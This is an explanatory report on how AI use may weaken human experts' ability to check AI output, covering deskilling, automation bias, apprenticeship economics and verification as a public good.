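# Keeping Human Experts Able to Check AI-Provided Knowledge

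## Background: what checking an AI's answer requires and how checkers are trained

An AI system marks a small spot in the left lung on a chest scan and rates it harmless. The radiologist who has to sign the report can save a few minutes by agreeing, but if the rating is wrong, agreeing sends a patient with early cancer home untreated. Lawyers face much the same choice when an AI system supplies case research, as do scientists with AI-written analyses and officials with AI-drafted briefings. All of these people are checkers, meaning that their job includes judging whether an AI system's output is correct.

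Checkers take years to train. Verification capacity is the amount of competent, independent checking that a profession or a society can do in a given time. AI could increase that capacity by freeing experts' time. It could also reduce it, because much of the routine work that AI systems now do is how earlier checkers learned their trade.

### Three ways to check an answer

The radiologist can redo the work by reading the scan without looking at the software's marks and then comparing the two readings. This takes as much skill and time as reading the scan without the software, so it cancels most of the time and effort the software saved. A hospital can do this for a sample of scans or for the most dangerous cases, but a lawyer with a week before trial cannot redo a search through a million documents.

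Inspecting the reasoning and the sources is usually quicker. The radiologist looks at the marked spot, compares it with last year's scan, and judges whether the features the software lists suggest a harmless growth. A lawyer opens the cited case and reads what the judge held. How much skill this takes depends on the error. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a cited case does not exist, but it takes a lawyer to see that a real case does not fit the client's facts. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, an analysis of university mathematics teaching, points out that a step-by-step explanation helps the reader when it is correct but makes the error more persuasive when it is wrong. A checker who looks only where the explanation leads will also miss anything the software overlooked, such as a second spot in the other lung.

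The checker can also wait for the outcome. A follow-up scan some months later can show whether the spot has grown, and a second laboratory can try to reproduce a result. Reading an outcome may take little expertise, but it takes time and good records, and someone has to bear the harm if the answer was wrong. For a patient with early cancer, the delay itself is harmful. Some outcomes are never observed or are hard to interpret: doctors rarely biopsy a spot that everyone has dismissed, and a policy may fail for reasons unrelated to the briefing behind it. A hospital that tracks outcomes over many patients can learn how far to trust its software in general, but the radiologist must still decide about this spot today.

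### Tacit knowledge and apprenticeship

Much of what a good checker uses is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, practical skill that its holder cannot fully put into words and that others learn mainly by working alongside that person. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) illustrates it with two nurses. The novice works through a checklist of vital-sign thresholds, medication times and charted symptoms. The experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register anything. The paper draws on the Dreyfus model of skill, in which learners begin with explicit rules and gradually come to see directly what a situation calls for. The psychologist Fernand Gobet disputes that model. He explains expertise by a large store of learned patterns that guide recognition and search,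 and he gives conscious analysis a bigger role. On both accounts, the nurse's skill comes from having met a great many cases, so the dispute has limited bearing on training.

The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes a radiologist who feels that something is wrong with an image before finding the lesion, and an economist who senses that a clean-looking model is missing a variable. It argues that such people learned by working through cases unaided, getting some wrong, and being corrected.

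Apprenticeship, in the broad sense, is any arrangement in which a beginner does useful work for an expert and learns from the expert. For example, a radiology resident writes a preliminary reading of a scan, and a senior doctor reads the same scan and corrects the resident's reading. Junior lawyers search for precedents and write first drafts, and they learn things from a partner's corrections that no textbook lists. Doctoral students run experiments under a supervisor and learn to tell a surprising result from a contaminated sample. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that doing research matters because it gives scientists expertise that the published literature leaves out, and that they need this expertise to judge an AI system's unexpected proposals.

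Junior policy analysts learn by writing memos for people who will argue with them. The Brookings commentary observes that a memo written with heavy AI help can look identical to a supervisor to one written without it. Anyone who judges analysts by how many memos they produce will prefer the faster method, but the slower one is what trains an analyst to notice, ten years later, that a senior colleague's argument does not hold. Lovett (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* that employers kept junior staff because they needed junior work done. Training future experts was a by-product, and few employers ever had to decide whether to pay for it separately.

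### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and failing to use it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A radiologist who read scans well for fifteen years, but reads them less well after three years of following the software's marks, has been deskilled. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, traces the worry about deskilling to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. A resident who has never had to search an unmarked scan may be a case of never-skilling. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe a second-year resident who produced a flawless clinical note with AI and then struggled to explain its reasoning.

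Deskilling and never-skilling both concern how well a person does a task without AI, but they have to be measured and remedied differently. To detect deskilling, a researcher can compare the same people before and after they start using AI. Never-skilled people have no earlier skill to measure against, so the researcher has to compare them with people who trained differently. Practice may restore a deskilled expert's ability, but a never-skilled beginner would be learning the skill for the first time. Medical writers add a third term, mis-skilling, for learning a faulty pattern from the AI's mistakes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that this can happen at any stage of a career, whenever someone absorbs a wrong answer without verifying it.

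Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it, and it can make checkers miss errors even when their skills are intact. Tsim and colleagues give the example of a first-year resident who hands a discharge summary to an AI system, glances over the result and submits it. The resident may well have been able to spot a mistake but did not look for one. Lovett likewise distinguishes the domain knowledge that lets an expert recognise an error from the questioning attitude that prompts the expert to look for one.

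Automation bias also affects whether a check is independent, meaning that its errors do not depend on the system being checked or on the interests of its maker. Suppose the software misses one cancer in ten, and a radiologist reading alone also misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If the radiologist simply follows the software, together they still miss one in ten, so the radiologist's review catches no additional cancers. Real pairs will usually fall somewhere between, because a cancer that is hard for the machine to detect is often hard for the doctor too. The value of a check therefore depends on how often the checker is right on the cases the machine got wrong, and the checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. A second AI system trained on the same data may not be an independent check, because it may make the same mistakes as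 the first. A developer's tests of its own product may not be independent either, because the developer has a stake in the result.

### Does checking need a producer's skill?

The worry about lost skill depends on the disputed premise that checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. If it does not, professions could give up much of their skill at producing answers and still be able to check them.

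Lovett defends a version of the premise called the "Validation Tether", which holds that people can oversee AI well only if they have deep knowledge of the field. Lovett distinguishes two levels of checking. Surface validation catches nonsense, broken formatting and internal contradictions, and workers can learn it simply by using AI. Substantive validation catches answers that read well but are wrong. A doctor needs clinical expertise to see that a recommended diagnosis matches the symptoms but ignores something particular to the patient, and a financial analyst needs to know the market to reject a risk assessment with perfect arithmetic but false assumptions.

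Computer scientists often start from the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a large website takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the asymmetry to search, because producing an answer requires looking through a vast space of possibilities and evaluating one does not. A related formal idea is the widely held belief that P does not equal NP, which says roughly that for some problems a solution is easy to check but hard to find. Human memory has a similar asymmetry, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) points to the long-studied difference between remembering a name and picking it out of a list.

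These examples are sound, but they come from tasks where answers are easy to test. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody has shown that medical diagnosis resembles it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* itself acknowledges that where no exact check exists, the evaluator judges quality only approximately, which raises the average standard of the chosen answers without guaranteeing that any one is correct. Even with the website, anyone can see that the pages load, but it takes an engineer who understands how the system fits together to recognise Lovett's example of code that runs correctly but will cause maintenance problems later.

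Osano makes the distinction more exact by separating bounded checks from unbounded ones. In a bounded check, a student who could never have solved a differential equation can substitute a proposed solution into it and see whether the two sides agree. No such substitution can show whether the equation was the right model of a growing population, or whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible, so those checks are unbounded. Osano argues that an unbounded check takes about as much competence as producing the answer, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

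A single task can contain both sorts. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike observes that confirming a possible bug in a program after someone points it out is much easier than finding it. The radiologist benefits in the same way when the software marks a spot, since judging one spot is easier than searching two lungs. When the software marks nothing, the radiologist loses this advantage, because confirming that a scan is clear requires searching all of it, just as it would without the software.

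The essay *No, AI won't deskill students* gives another argument against the premise. A football coach is often a mediocre player, and a good editor can say exactly what is wrong with a novel they could never have written. The essay argues that producing work is one way to train judgement, but that students could instead learn by judging the AI's work and being corrected when they judge badly. It also argues that if AI is unreliable at a task, people who cannot catch its mistakes will hand in bad work and suffer for it, so they have a reason to learn. If AI is reliable, they no longer need the skill, and losing it does them no harm, as with long division.

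The point about coaches and editors is a good one, and it narrows the disagreement. Osano does not claim that producing work is the only way to learn judgement, and calls it an open empirical question whether AI could support the same learning in other ways. The remaining dispute is over whether training in judgement alone works as well, and whether anybody will provide it. The dilemma is a weaker argument. Its first half depends on someone recognising bad work, which requires the very checkers whose supply is in doubt. Its second half does not cover a system that is right so often that people stop checking, but wrong often enough to do damage. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

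Optimists' favourite precedent is mental arithmetic. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (2025), regards most deskilling as benign in the long view: sailors gave up reading the stars for the sextant and the sextant for satellites, and navigation improved each time. He adds that reserve skills need only exist somewhere in the system, which is why the US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation in case an enemy jams the satellites. Osano replies that calculators were safe for reasons that don't apply to generative AI. Students learned the basis of arithmetic before relying on calculators, and still had to learn everything beyond calculation themselves. Calculators were also dependable within their range and gave no answers outside it. Generative AI produces plausible output at every level and gives no signal when it passes the limit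 of its competence. The naval example differs from AI in a similar way, because a navigator knows when the satellite signal has gone and can use the sextant, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks like a right one. Appiah himself expects mastery to move from producing work to appraising it, which he says presupposes competence in the human partner.

### Five claims

The worry that AI use will weaken people's ability to check AI output matters only while that output needs human checking. Lovett accepts that if AI systems became reliable enough to work without oversight, the problem would instead be displaced workers. The argument for this worry can be divided into five claims, which need different evidence.

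1. Working experts who rely on AI lose skill. The test is their unassisted performance before and after.
2. Beginners who learn with AI do not gain the skill. The test is how they perform with the AI switched off, against beginners who learned without it.
3. Fewer beginners get posts in which they could learn. Employment records can show a decline, though researchers then have to separate AI from other causes, such as a weak economy.
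4. AI errors therefore go uncaught. To measure this, someone has to know the right answer from elsewhere, for instance by putting planted errors, known mistakes, into a checker's workload and counting how many the checker finds.
5. Nobody has enough reason to prevent any of this. Lovett's version is that expertise is a shared resource on which every employer draws and which none has a sufficient interest in renewing.

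One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, experts might lose some speed at searching scans but keep the judgement that catches dangerous mistakes, and firms might hire fewer beginners but train them better. The claim that weaker skills lead to uncaught errors needs its own evidence, because people with intact skills can also miss errors through automation bias or lack of time, and extra practice would do little to prevent that. Lovett presents the decline of whole professions as a prediction that evidence could refute, and does not say that anyone has yet observed it.

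## Economic models of apprenticeship when machines do junior work

Economics has a more exact version of Lovett's point that employers trained experts as a by-product of needing junior work. In the 1960s Gary Becker asked who would pay for a skill that a worker can take to another employer. A bank that spends heavily on training an analyst may lose the analyst to a rival that spent nothing. The analyst will profit from the skill for decades but usually has no savings, and lenders won't advance the money because they can't seize a skill if the borrower defaults. An expert who trains someone now in return for payment later also risks not being paid. Kellogg Insight gives the example of a novice chef who learns everything a master knows, then opens a restaurant without ever repaying the master.

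Beginners can pay for training with their work, though. In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) work out the best contract an expert can offer an apprentice who has no money and can leave at any time. Under this contract, the apprentice works for little or no pay, and works harder than would be efficient. In *The AI Becker problem*, a post on Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano writes that a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If software reviews the contracts for almost nothing, the associate can no longer pay for training with that work.

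### Ide's model: who learns from whom

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models this bargain across a whole economy. Everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert, and every generation is the same size. Novices start out identical and without money, while experts differ in skill. Anyone can see how skilled an expert is, but only the novices who work alongside that expert learn those skills. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the mentor and takes on novices in the next period.

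Each producing expert runs one project containing N routine tasks. Machines can do I of these tasks and novices do the rest, one each, so a project needs N − I novices. Ide assumes that this number is greater than one, so there are too few novices for every expert to run a project. The least skilled experts get none and stop producing. In every generation the lowest skill levels disappear, while each of the best experts passes on their skill to more than one novice. The economy grows because of this copying. In the long run output grows each period by a factor of (N − I)^θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when extremely skilled experts are more common.

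Novices compete for the best mentors by accepting lower wages, since a better mentor means higher earnings later. But wages cannot fall below zero, because novices have only their labour to pay with. Ide calls the most skilled experts oversubscribed because they pay nothing and novices would still give up more to work for them. A wage of zero in the model represents poor pay relative to the hours, as in a medical residency. Ide suggests that this oversubscription helps explain why McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants, but grants that firms also reject people for lack of ability.

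In Ide's illustration, N is 2.7 and I is 1, so each working expert takes on 1.7 novices. Out of 100 experts, the best 59 train all 100 novices. If machines then learn to do another half a task per project that novices used to do, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, and 83 experts are needed to employ the same 100. Every novice still has a job, but the 24 additional experts training them are all less skilled than the original 59.

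The effect on output is a product of three factors:

output with automation ÷ output without it = (m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt)

Here m and h are the productivity of machines and novices, Δ is the amount of newly automated work per project, and t is the number of periods since the change. The factor (m/h)^Δ is the gain from machines doing the work better than novices. The middle factor is the gain from the 24 previously idle experts who now produce. Both gains are immediate and constant. The last factor starts at one and shrinks every period, because more novices learn from weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves.

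In the illustration, machines are twice as productive as novices and θ is 0.5. Compared with no automation, output is 68% higher immediately, 41% higher after one period and 19% higher after two. The advantage is gone after three periods, and after four, output is 16% lower. Ide's discount factor corresponds to ten-year periods, so the advantage disappears about thirty years after adoption. Automation reduces growth per period from 30% to under 10%. Even with future income discounted at Ide's rate, automation lowers total income by more than 17% in this example.

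Oversubscribed experts automate anyway because they don't bear the full cost of cutting a place, which includes the large future income the novice loses. If novices could borrow, they would offer the expert enough to keep the place open whenever the place was worth more than the machine. Because they can't, the expert compares the machine only with the novice's labour and chooses the machine.

The result can reverse if experts use the time that machines save to run more projects. Suppose a law partner runs two cases with five juniors on each, and automation cuts the need to three juniors a case. The partner then trains twelve juniors instead of ten if the time saved allows four cases, but only nine if it allows three. Ide shows that when the supervision hours for each task add together, the best experts always have fewer novices, because machine work makes up more of each project and takes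 more of the expert's time. For the number of novices to rise, automating a task has to save more supervision time than the task itself needed, as it might if a partner loses time at every interruption. The machines also have to be much more productive than novices. Technology that creates enough valuable new work for novices also speeds up growth, because the best experts then take on more of them. Ide cites an estimate that 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles introduced since 1940.

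Ide's results depend heavily on the assumption that every routine task teaches equally well. If machines take over only tasks from which novices learn nothing, Ide finds no loss of knowledge. If an expert with fewer novices teaches each one better, that may also offset some of the loss. Endless growth requires an endless supply of ever better skills to copy, which Ide treats as a simplification.

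The claim that novices will end up with weaker mentors is so far a prediction. Payroll studies have found weaker junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI, but they have not tracked whom the affected juniors work for instead, and Ide has only press reports of graduates joining smaller firms. The best evidence comes from outside AI. Oyer found in 2006 that economists who looked for their first academic post in a weak year started at lower-ranked institutions and did less productive research for years afterwards. This supports the idea that a first placement matters, but it doesn't show that AI is changing placements.

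### Garicano and Rayo: when one apprenticeship is worth offering

In Ide's model, experts always want some novices. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo ask whether a single expert would still want one. *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017), their version without AI, found that the expert teaches slowly, since a novice who has learned everything has no reason to stay. At the start, the expert gives away enough training for the novice to produce about 37% (1/e) of what a fully trained person would. The novice earns the remaining knowledge by working.

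In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model two effects of AI on apprenticeship. AI raises the minimum skill an apprentice needs to do paid work, because an expert will no longer pay for work that AI does as well. It may also make a fully trained person more productive. In the revised version, Garicano and Rayo define the "expertise leverage ratio" as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, the apprenticeship is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI.

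This threshold fits the earlier rule. When the ratio is above e, AI can do only the work of a novice who produces less than 37% of full output. The expert was already giving that much training away for free, so the novice still has just as much left to buy. When the ratio is below e, AI has some of the knowledge that the expert used to sell, so training gets shorter and the expert has less time to profit from the novice's work.

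Suppose a fully trained lawyer using AI produces $900 of work an hour, and a beginner has to produce $300 to outperform the AI. The ratio is 3, and the apprenticeship is guaranteed to survive. If the AI improves until the beginner has to produce $450, while the trained lawyer's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2. The apprenticeship may still survive, because the trained lawyer's higher output can make up for the shorter training, but its survival is no longer guaranteed. Kim (2026), in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, reports that Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor (what a beginner must produce) and the ceiling (what a trained lawyer produces with AI).

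A better tool can therefore help or harm training, depending on which level it raises more. Kim suggests that a company could estimate the ratio by comparing what trained staff produce using AI with what AI produces alone. An earlier version of the paper defined the ratio this way. Kim gives no figure for any profession. The argument also depends on trainees being unable to pay in advance or commit to paying later. An enforceable agreement to work for lower pay after training would weaken the argument.

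### How quickly expertise would run down

Neither model deals with how slowly a profession's knowledge would fade once its juniors had less practice. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, who also argue that markets will supply too little checking, have an equation for this:

dS/dt = δ·Te^γ·(Tm + σ·Tsim)^(1−γ) − d·S

- S is the stock of practical expertise, and dS/dt is how fast it changes.
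- Te is the share of people's time that goes to formal education.
- Tm is the share that goes to measurable work, meaning tasks whose results can be recorded and scored. Most routine junior work falls here.
- Tsim is the share that goes to practice undertaken mainly to learn, such as a mock trial.
- σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely such practice matches the real thing.
- γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of theory relative to practice.
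- d is the fraction of the stock that disappears each year.
- δ sets how much expertise a given mix of study and practice produces. Catalini and colleagues leave it undefined beside the equation and use the same letter elsewhere for research productivity, but it cancels out of the comparison below.

The stock of expertise settles where new expertise just replaces what is lost, at S = δ·Te^γ·(Tm + σ·Tsim)^(1−γ) ÷ d. If γ = 0.3, practice matters more than theory, and if d = 0.05, a twentieth of the stock disappears each year. With these values, if nobody uses simulation at first and automation suddenly halves practice while education stays the same, the long-run stock falls to 0.5^0.7, or about 62%, of its old level. The decline is slow, and after t years the stock is 0.62 + 0.38·e^(−0.05t) times its original level.

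| Years after practice halves | Expertise with no replacement | Expertise if simulation at σ = 0.5 fills the lost hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 96% |
| 10 | 85% | 93% |
| 20 | 76% | 88% |
| Long run | 62% | 82% |

Half of the eventual loss of expertise takes about fourteen years to appear, and a profession that tested its members after five years would detect less than a quarter of it. In the simulation column, each lost hour of real practice is replaced by an hour of simulation worth half as much, so effective practice is 75% of its old level and expertise settles at 0.75^0.7, or about 0.82.

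In Catalini and colleagues' model, the capacity to steer and check AI is the stock of expertise multiplied by the hours people spend on that work. A profession whose stock had fallen to 62% would therefore need over 60% more hours to check as much as before. If AI systems were also producing more output, the shortfall would be greater.

The size of the loss depends mainly on γ. With γ at 0.7, the same halving of practice would leave the long-run stock at 81%. The parameter d affects how fast the stock declines but not the percentage by which it eventually falls. Because the equation multiplies education by practice, a profession with no practice gains no expertise, however much its members study. In the example, making up for halved practice through study alone would take five times as much study. Catalini and colleagues argue for this form on the grounds that production reveals failures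 that theory did not predict, but they give no measured values for the equation.

The equation also leaves out time spent checking, so in the model an expert who spends all day judging AI output learns nothing from it. The essay *No, AI won't deskill students* argues instead that people can learn judgement by judging and being corrected. If so, the equation overstates the decline wherever checkers find out about their mistakes.

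### Giving juniors the work that AI cannot do

Hours of practice may also count for different amounts. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, a working paper revised in October 2026, assumes that juniors become seniors only by working without AI on tasks that AI does not yet cover. Practice on the covered tasks builds a fluency that the tool already supplies. The paper's "pipeline index" measures how much of the useful practice remains:

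pipeline index = n·(1 − u)·(1 − c) ÷ [n₀·(1 − c₀)]

Here n is the number of juniors in a firm, u is how heavily they rely on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is the share of the firm's tasks that AI covers. The zeros mark the values in November 2022. An index of 1 means the firm produces enough seniors to replace those who retired under the old arrangement.

In the main scenario, the index falls to 0.36 by 2035. By that year, the firm has 96% as many juniors as in 2022, and the share of tasks outside AI's coverage has fallen from 50% to 43%, or 87% of its original level. Juniors' reliance on AI is 0.57, so their unaided practice is 0.43 of what it was. Multiplying these three factors gives the index, since 0.96 × 0.87 × 0.43 is about 0.36. Most of the fall comes from juniors handing work to AI, so counting juniors would reveal little of the problem, as in Ide's model.

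The firm can respond by giving juniors some of the uncovered work to do unaided, which Catrinescu calls frontier apprenticeship. If they get a fifth of it, the index in 2035 is 0.59, still well below 1. But the firm also needs fewer seniors by then, and the number it has stays within 2% of the number it needs through 2050. Juniors do this difficult work less well, however, so the firm loses about 4% of its task output each year.

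Without the arrangement, the firm loses nothing until 2032, when it starts to run short of seniors. The loss is 1.5% of task output in 2035 and 9% in 2050, compared with 4.1% and 4.7% with the arrangement. A firm planning to 2050 might well accept the larger early loss. But the managers in the model plan about three years ahead, so Catrinescu expects them to refuse the arrangement.

Among these inputs, Catrinescu sets the productivity gains from AI to match experiments with customer-support agents, consultants and programmers, but assumes the share of tasks that AI covered in 2022, the skill that makes someone a senior and the speed at which AI reaches new tasks. The index barely changes with how much of a firm's knowledge is specific to that firm. It is far more sensitive to how much juniors delegate. In 2035 it is 0.52 with a weaker tool, 0.11 with a stronger one, and zero with AI agents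 to which juniors delegate everything.

The model's most questionable assumption is its rule about which practice counts. In its own firm of 2022, juniors did the routine tasks and seniors did the rest, yet enough juniors became seniors to replace those who retired, so it is not obvious why routine work should have stopped teaching anything. Catrinescu also gives no credit for work done with AI, even when the junior is responsible for the result, and calls this the paper's sharpest open question. The model also cannot represent a junior who attempts a task alone before seeing the AI's answer. That junior would get the practice and the client would still receive the better version, so the 4% cost may be an overestimate for some kinds of work.

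Catrinescu proposes using job advertisements to test whether juniors now have to learn on the hardest work. If they do, the tasks listed in entry-level advertisements for occupations exposed to AI should have become more senior between 2023 and 2026. The share of advertisements that list AI skills, 35% in one American survey, would not answer this question, because a junior can use AI on routine work as easily as on hard work.

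## Economic models of checking as a public good

A hospital that can train good checkers still has a reason to train too few, because much of what a checker finds helps people who never paid for the training. If a radiologist discovers that the hospital's software misses small tumours behind the heart, and the hospital publishes the finding, every other hospital with that software can allow for the mistake. Economists call something a public good when nobody can keep people who don't pay from benefiting (it is non-excludable) and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else (it is non-rival).

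The published error report meets both conditions for a public good. An hour of the radiologist's time meets neither, because the hospital can refuse to lend the radiologist out, and an hour spent on the hospital's scans is unavailable for anyone else's. Some other things that checkers produce or need meet only one condition.

| | Can the owner keep non-payers out? | Does one use leave less for others? | Economists' term |
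|---|---|---|---|
| Published error report | No | No | Public good |
| Expert's working hour | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Subscription database of known AI errors | Yes | No | Club good |
| Profession's pool of trained checkers | Mostly not | Yes, because each expert can fill only one post | Common-pool resource |

Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should buy. With a private good, each buyer stops when one more unit would cost more than it is worth to that buyer. With a public good everyone benefits from the same unit, so the benefits have to be added together:

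MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, meaning what one more unit is worth to them, and MC is what that unit costs.

Suppose ten hospitals use the same diagnostic software. Training one additional competent checker, who will test the software and publish its errors, costs 500,000 and is worth 100,000 to each hospital. The total benefit is 1,000,000, twice the cost. But a hospital that paid alone would lose 400,000, so none does. Six hospitals could split the cost and each gain about 17,000. The other four would gain the full 100,000 without paying, so every hospital would prefer to be one of those four.

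Later checkers usually add less, because the earlier ones have already found the obvious errors. If a second checker is worth 80,000 to each hospital, a third 60,000 and a fourth 40,000, the ten hospitals should train three. Large buyers reduce the shortfall but do not remove it. A chain that owned six of the ten hospitals would train the first checker by itself, for a benefit of 600,000, but not the second, which would bring it only 480,000.

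The example depends on the checker's findings being public. If the checker's only job were reading one hospital's scans, that hospital would get nearly all the benefit and have good reason to pay. Its main worry would then be Becker's, that the checker might leave for a rival.

### Who bears the cost of an unchecked answer

Catalini and colleagues apply this reasoning to deployers, the firms that put AI systems to work. When one deployer checks its AI carefully, it produces precedents, tools and knowledge about failures that make checking cheaper for every other deployer. It pays the whole cost and receives a small part of the benefit. In their model, each deployer goes on checking until

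κ′(v) = ϑ·(1 − τ)·L·∂s/∂V

- v is one deployer's checking effort, and κ′(v) is the cost of a little more of it.
- V is the total effort of all deployers. The share of AI work that people can afford to check is s, and ∂s/∂V is how much a little more total effort raises that share.
- L is the amount of AI work.
- τ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the AI's work matches what people intended, so 1 − τ is the part of the unchecked work that goes wrong.
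- ϑ is the fraction of the resulting social cost that the deployer bears.

In the model, deployers do the socially best amount of checking, v(best), only when they bear the full social cost (ϑ = 1). When ϑ is lower, they check too little, so v(market) < v(best). If the marginal cost of checking rises in proportion to the amount of checking and the marginal benefit is constant, a deployer that bears a fifth of the social cost does a fifth of the socially best amount. The shortfall is worse when buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, because the cheaper unchecked work then drives checked work off the market.

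Legal liability raises ϑ by making deployers pay for harm. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to employ expert checkers in health care, finance and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm, but not where harm is spread thinly over many people or appears years later. In a related single-firm equation, spending on checking rises with liability and the amount of AI work, and falls as the AI becomes more reliable.

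Ordinary liability would still leave ϑ below 1, because a hospital that has to compensate patients harmed by its own software earns nothing from the mistakes its error report prevents elsewhere. Liability therefore gives the hospital more reason to check than to share its findings. It could even discourage sharing, since a patient's lawyer could use a published list of errors. The inequality follows from assuming that ϑ is below 1, so what matters in practice is how far below 1 it is in a given industry.

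### Benchmarks as a parallel case

A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. Anyone can read the published scores, including a hospital choosing between two products. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private producers invest too little in keeping benchmarks informative. A producer who receives only a fraction α of a benchmark's value to society invests until

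α·V′(B)·∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Here B is the benchmark's validity (how well its scores reflect real ability), and V′(B) is the social value of a little more validity. ∂B/∂I is how much validity an extra unit of investment adds, and C′(I) is what that unit costs. The condition for the socially best investment is the same but without α. As with ϑ, under-investment follows from assuming that α is below 1.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A question can separate two AI systems only if one of them gets it wrong, so easy questions stop separating systems as they improve. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language test on which AI systems passed human performance within eighteen months of its introduction. People near the top of their fields have to write the replacement questions, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. Publishing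 a question can also make it less useful, because once it enters the training data, a system may recall the answer.

Unlike an error report, a benchmark loses value when everyone can see it. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. Outsiders would have to trust whoever holds the questions.

Their evidence on the cost of such work comes from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals to evaluate AI. Its data on more than a thousand credentialed people show a pay premium for work that requires judgement and is hard to reduce to rules, which suggests that people who can do it are scarce. The premium doesn't show that anybody buys too little of their work, since pay would also be high if AI companies were buying a lot of it.

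### Expertise as a commons

Lovett compares the pool of trained experts to a shared pasture. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who each gain the full value of one more animal on common land, while all of them share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. In Lovett's version, a firm that cuts an entry-level job keeps all the savings, and every employer in the profession shares the later shortage of experts. The firm can still hire people others trained, consult outside specialists and rely on regulators who employ experts.

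Checking AI output doesn't use up experts, so Lovett argues that the damage occurs when employers don't replace experts who retire. Herders can see bare ground, but this damage is hard to notice because experienced staff keep catching AI errors for years after their employers stop training successors.

Lovett expects this problem only in occupations where AI does the work beginners used to learn from, schools cannot replace that experience, and employers hire from a common pool. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed because beginners there learn largely through physical work that AI does not do.

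Hardin thought ruin was almost inevitable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that had kept shared resources in good condition, and Lovett builds on her findings. These communities decided who could use the resource, monitored its use, punished violations lightly at first and more heavily if repeated, and gave users a say in the rules. Lovett sees few such arrangements in the most vulnerable professions, especially those without strong licensing.

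The comparison with a pasture has a weakness because it leaves out experts' pay. If fewer people train, pay should rise, which should lead more people to train. This correction would be slow where training takes ten years, and weak where beginners cannot borrow to pay for it. An expert's pay also does not include the benefit to people who never employ the expert, such as the other nine hospitals in the example.

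Lovett treats it as established that people who perform better with AI do not necessarily perform better without it, but his claim that whole professions will be depleted is still only a prediction. If he is right, the damage should appear first in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and where people learn mainly on the job.

### Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a different shared resource, the general knowledge that a community builds up as its members solve their own problems. A doctor, for example, needs both general knowledge about diseases and treatments and knowledge of the particular patient. In the model, knowing the patient is worth nothing without the general knowledge needed to interpret the symptoms. General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and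 treatments appear.

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds slightly to what the profession knows. The doctor gets the whole benefit of understanding the patient but almost none of the benefit to the profession, and so ignores the second benefit when deciding how hard to work. AI gives advice only about the patient, and the better that advice is, the less the doctor's own investigation adds to understanding the patient. General knowledge makes investigation more useful, because a doctor who understands the disease gains more from examining the patient closely.

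Two equations describe the process, in slightly simplified notation:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + k·e) + Σ²

e^(α−1) = λ·P(X)·p(Y), where Y = Y₀ + λe + A

- X is the stock of general knowledge, expressed as precision, so a higher number means more accurate knowledge.
- e is each person's effort, and k is how much that effort adds to the shared stock. A larger community, or one that shares better, has a higher k.
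- Σ² is how fast general knowledge goes out of date.
- Y is the precision of a person's knowledge about the case. It combines what anyone would know anyway (Y₀), what effort adds (λe) and the AI's advice (A).
- P(X) is the chance that an estimate with precision X is close enough to the truth, and p(Y) is how much a little more precision about the case raises the corresponding chance.
- α sets how steeply the cost of effort rises.

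In the effort equation, the left side is what the doctor gives up to make a little more effort, and the right side is what the doctor gains from it. Better AI advice raises Y, so each further improvement in Y helps less and effort falls. The stock of general knowledge then shrinks, which lowers P(X) and reduces effort again.

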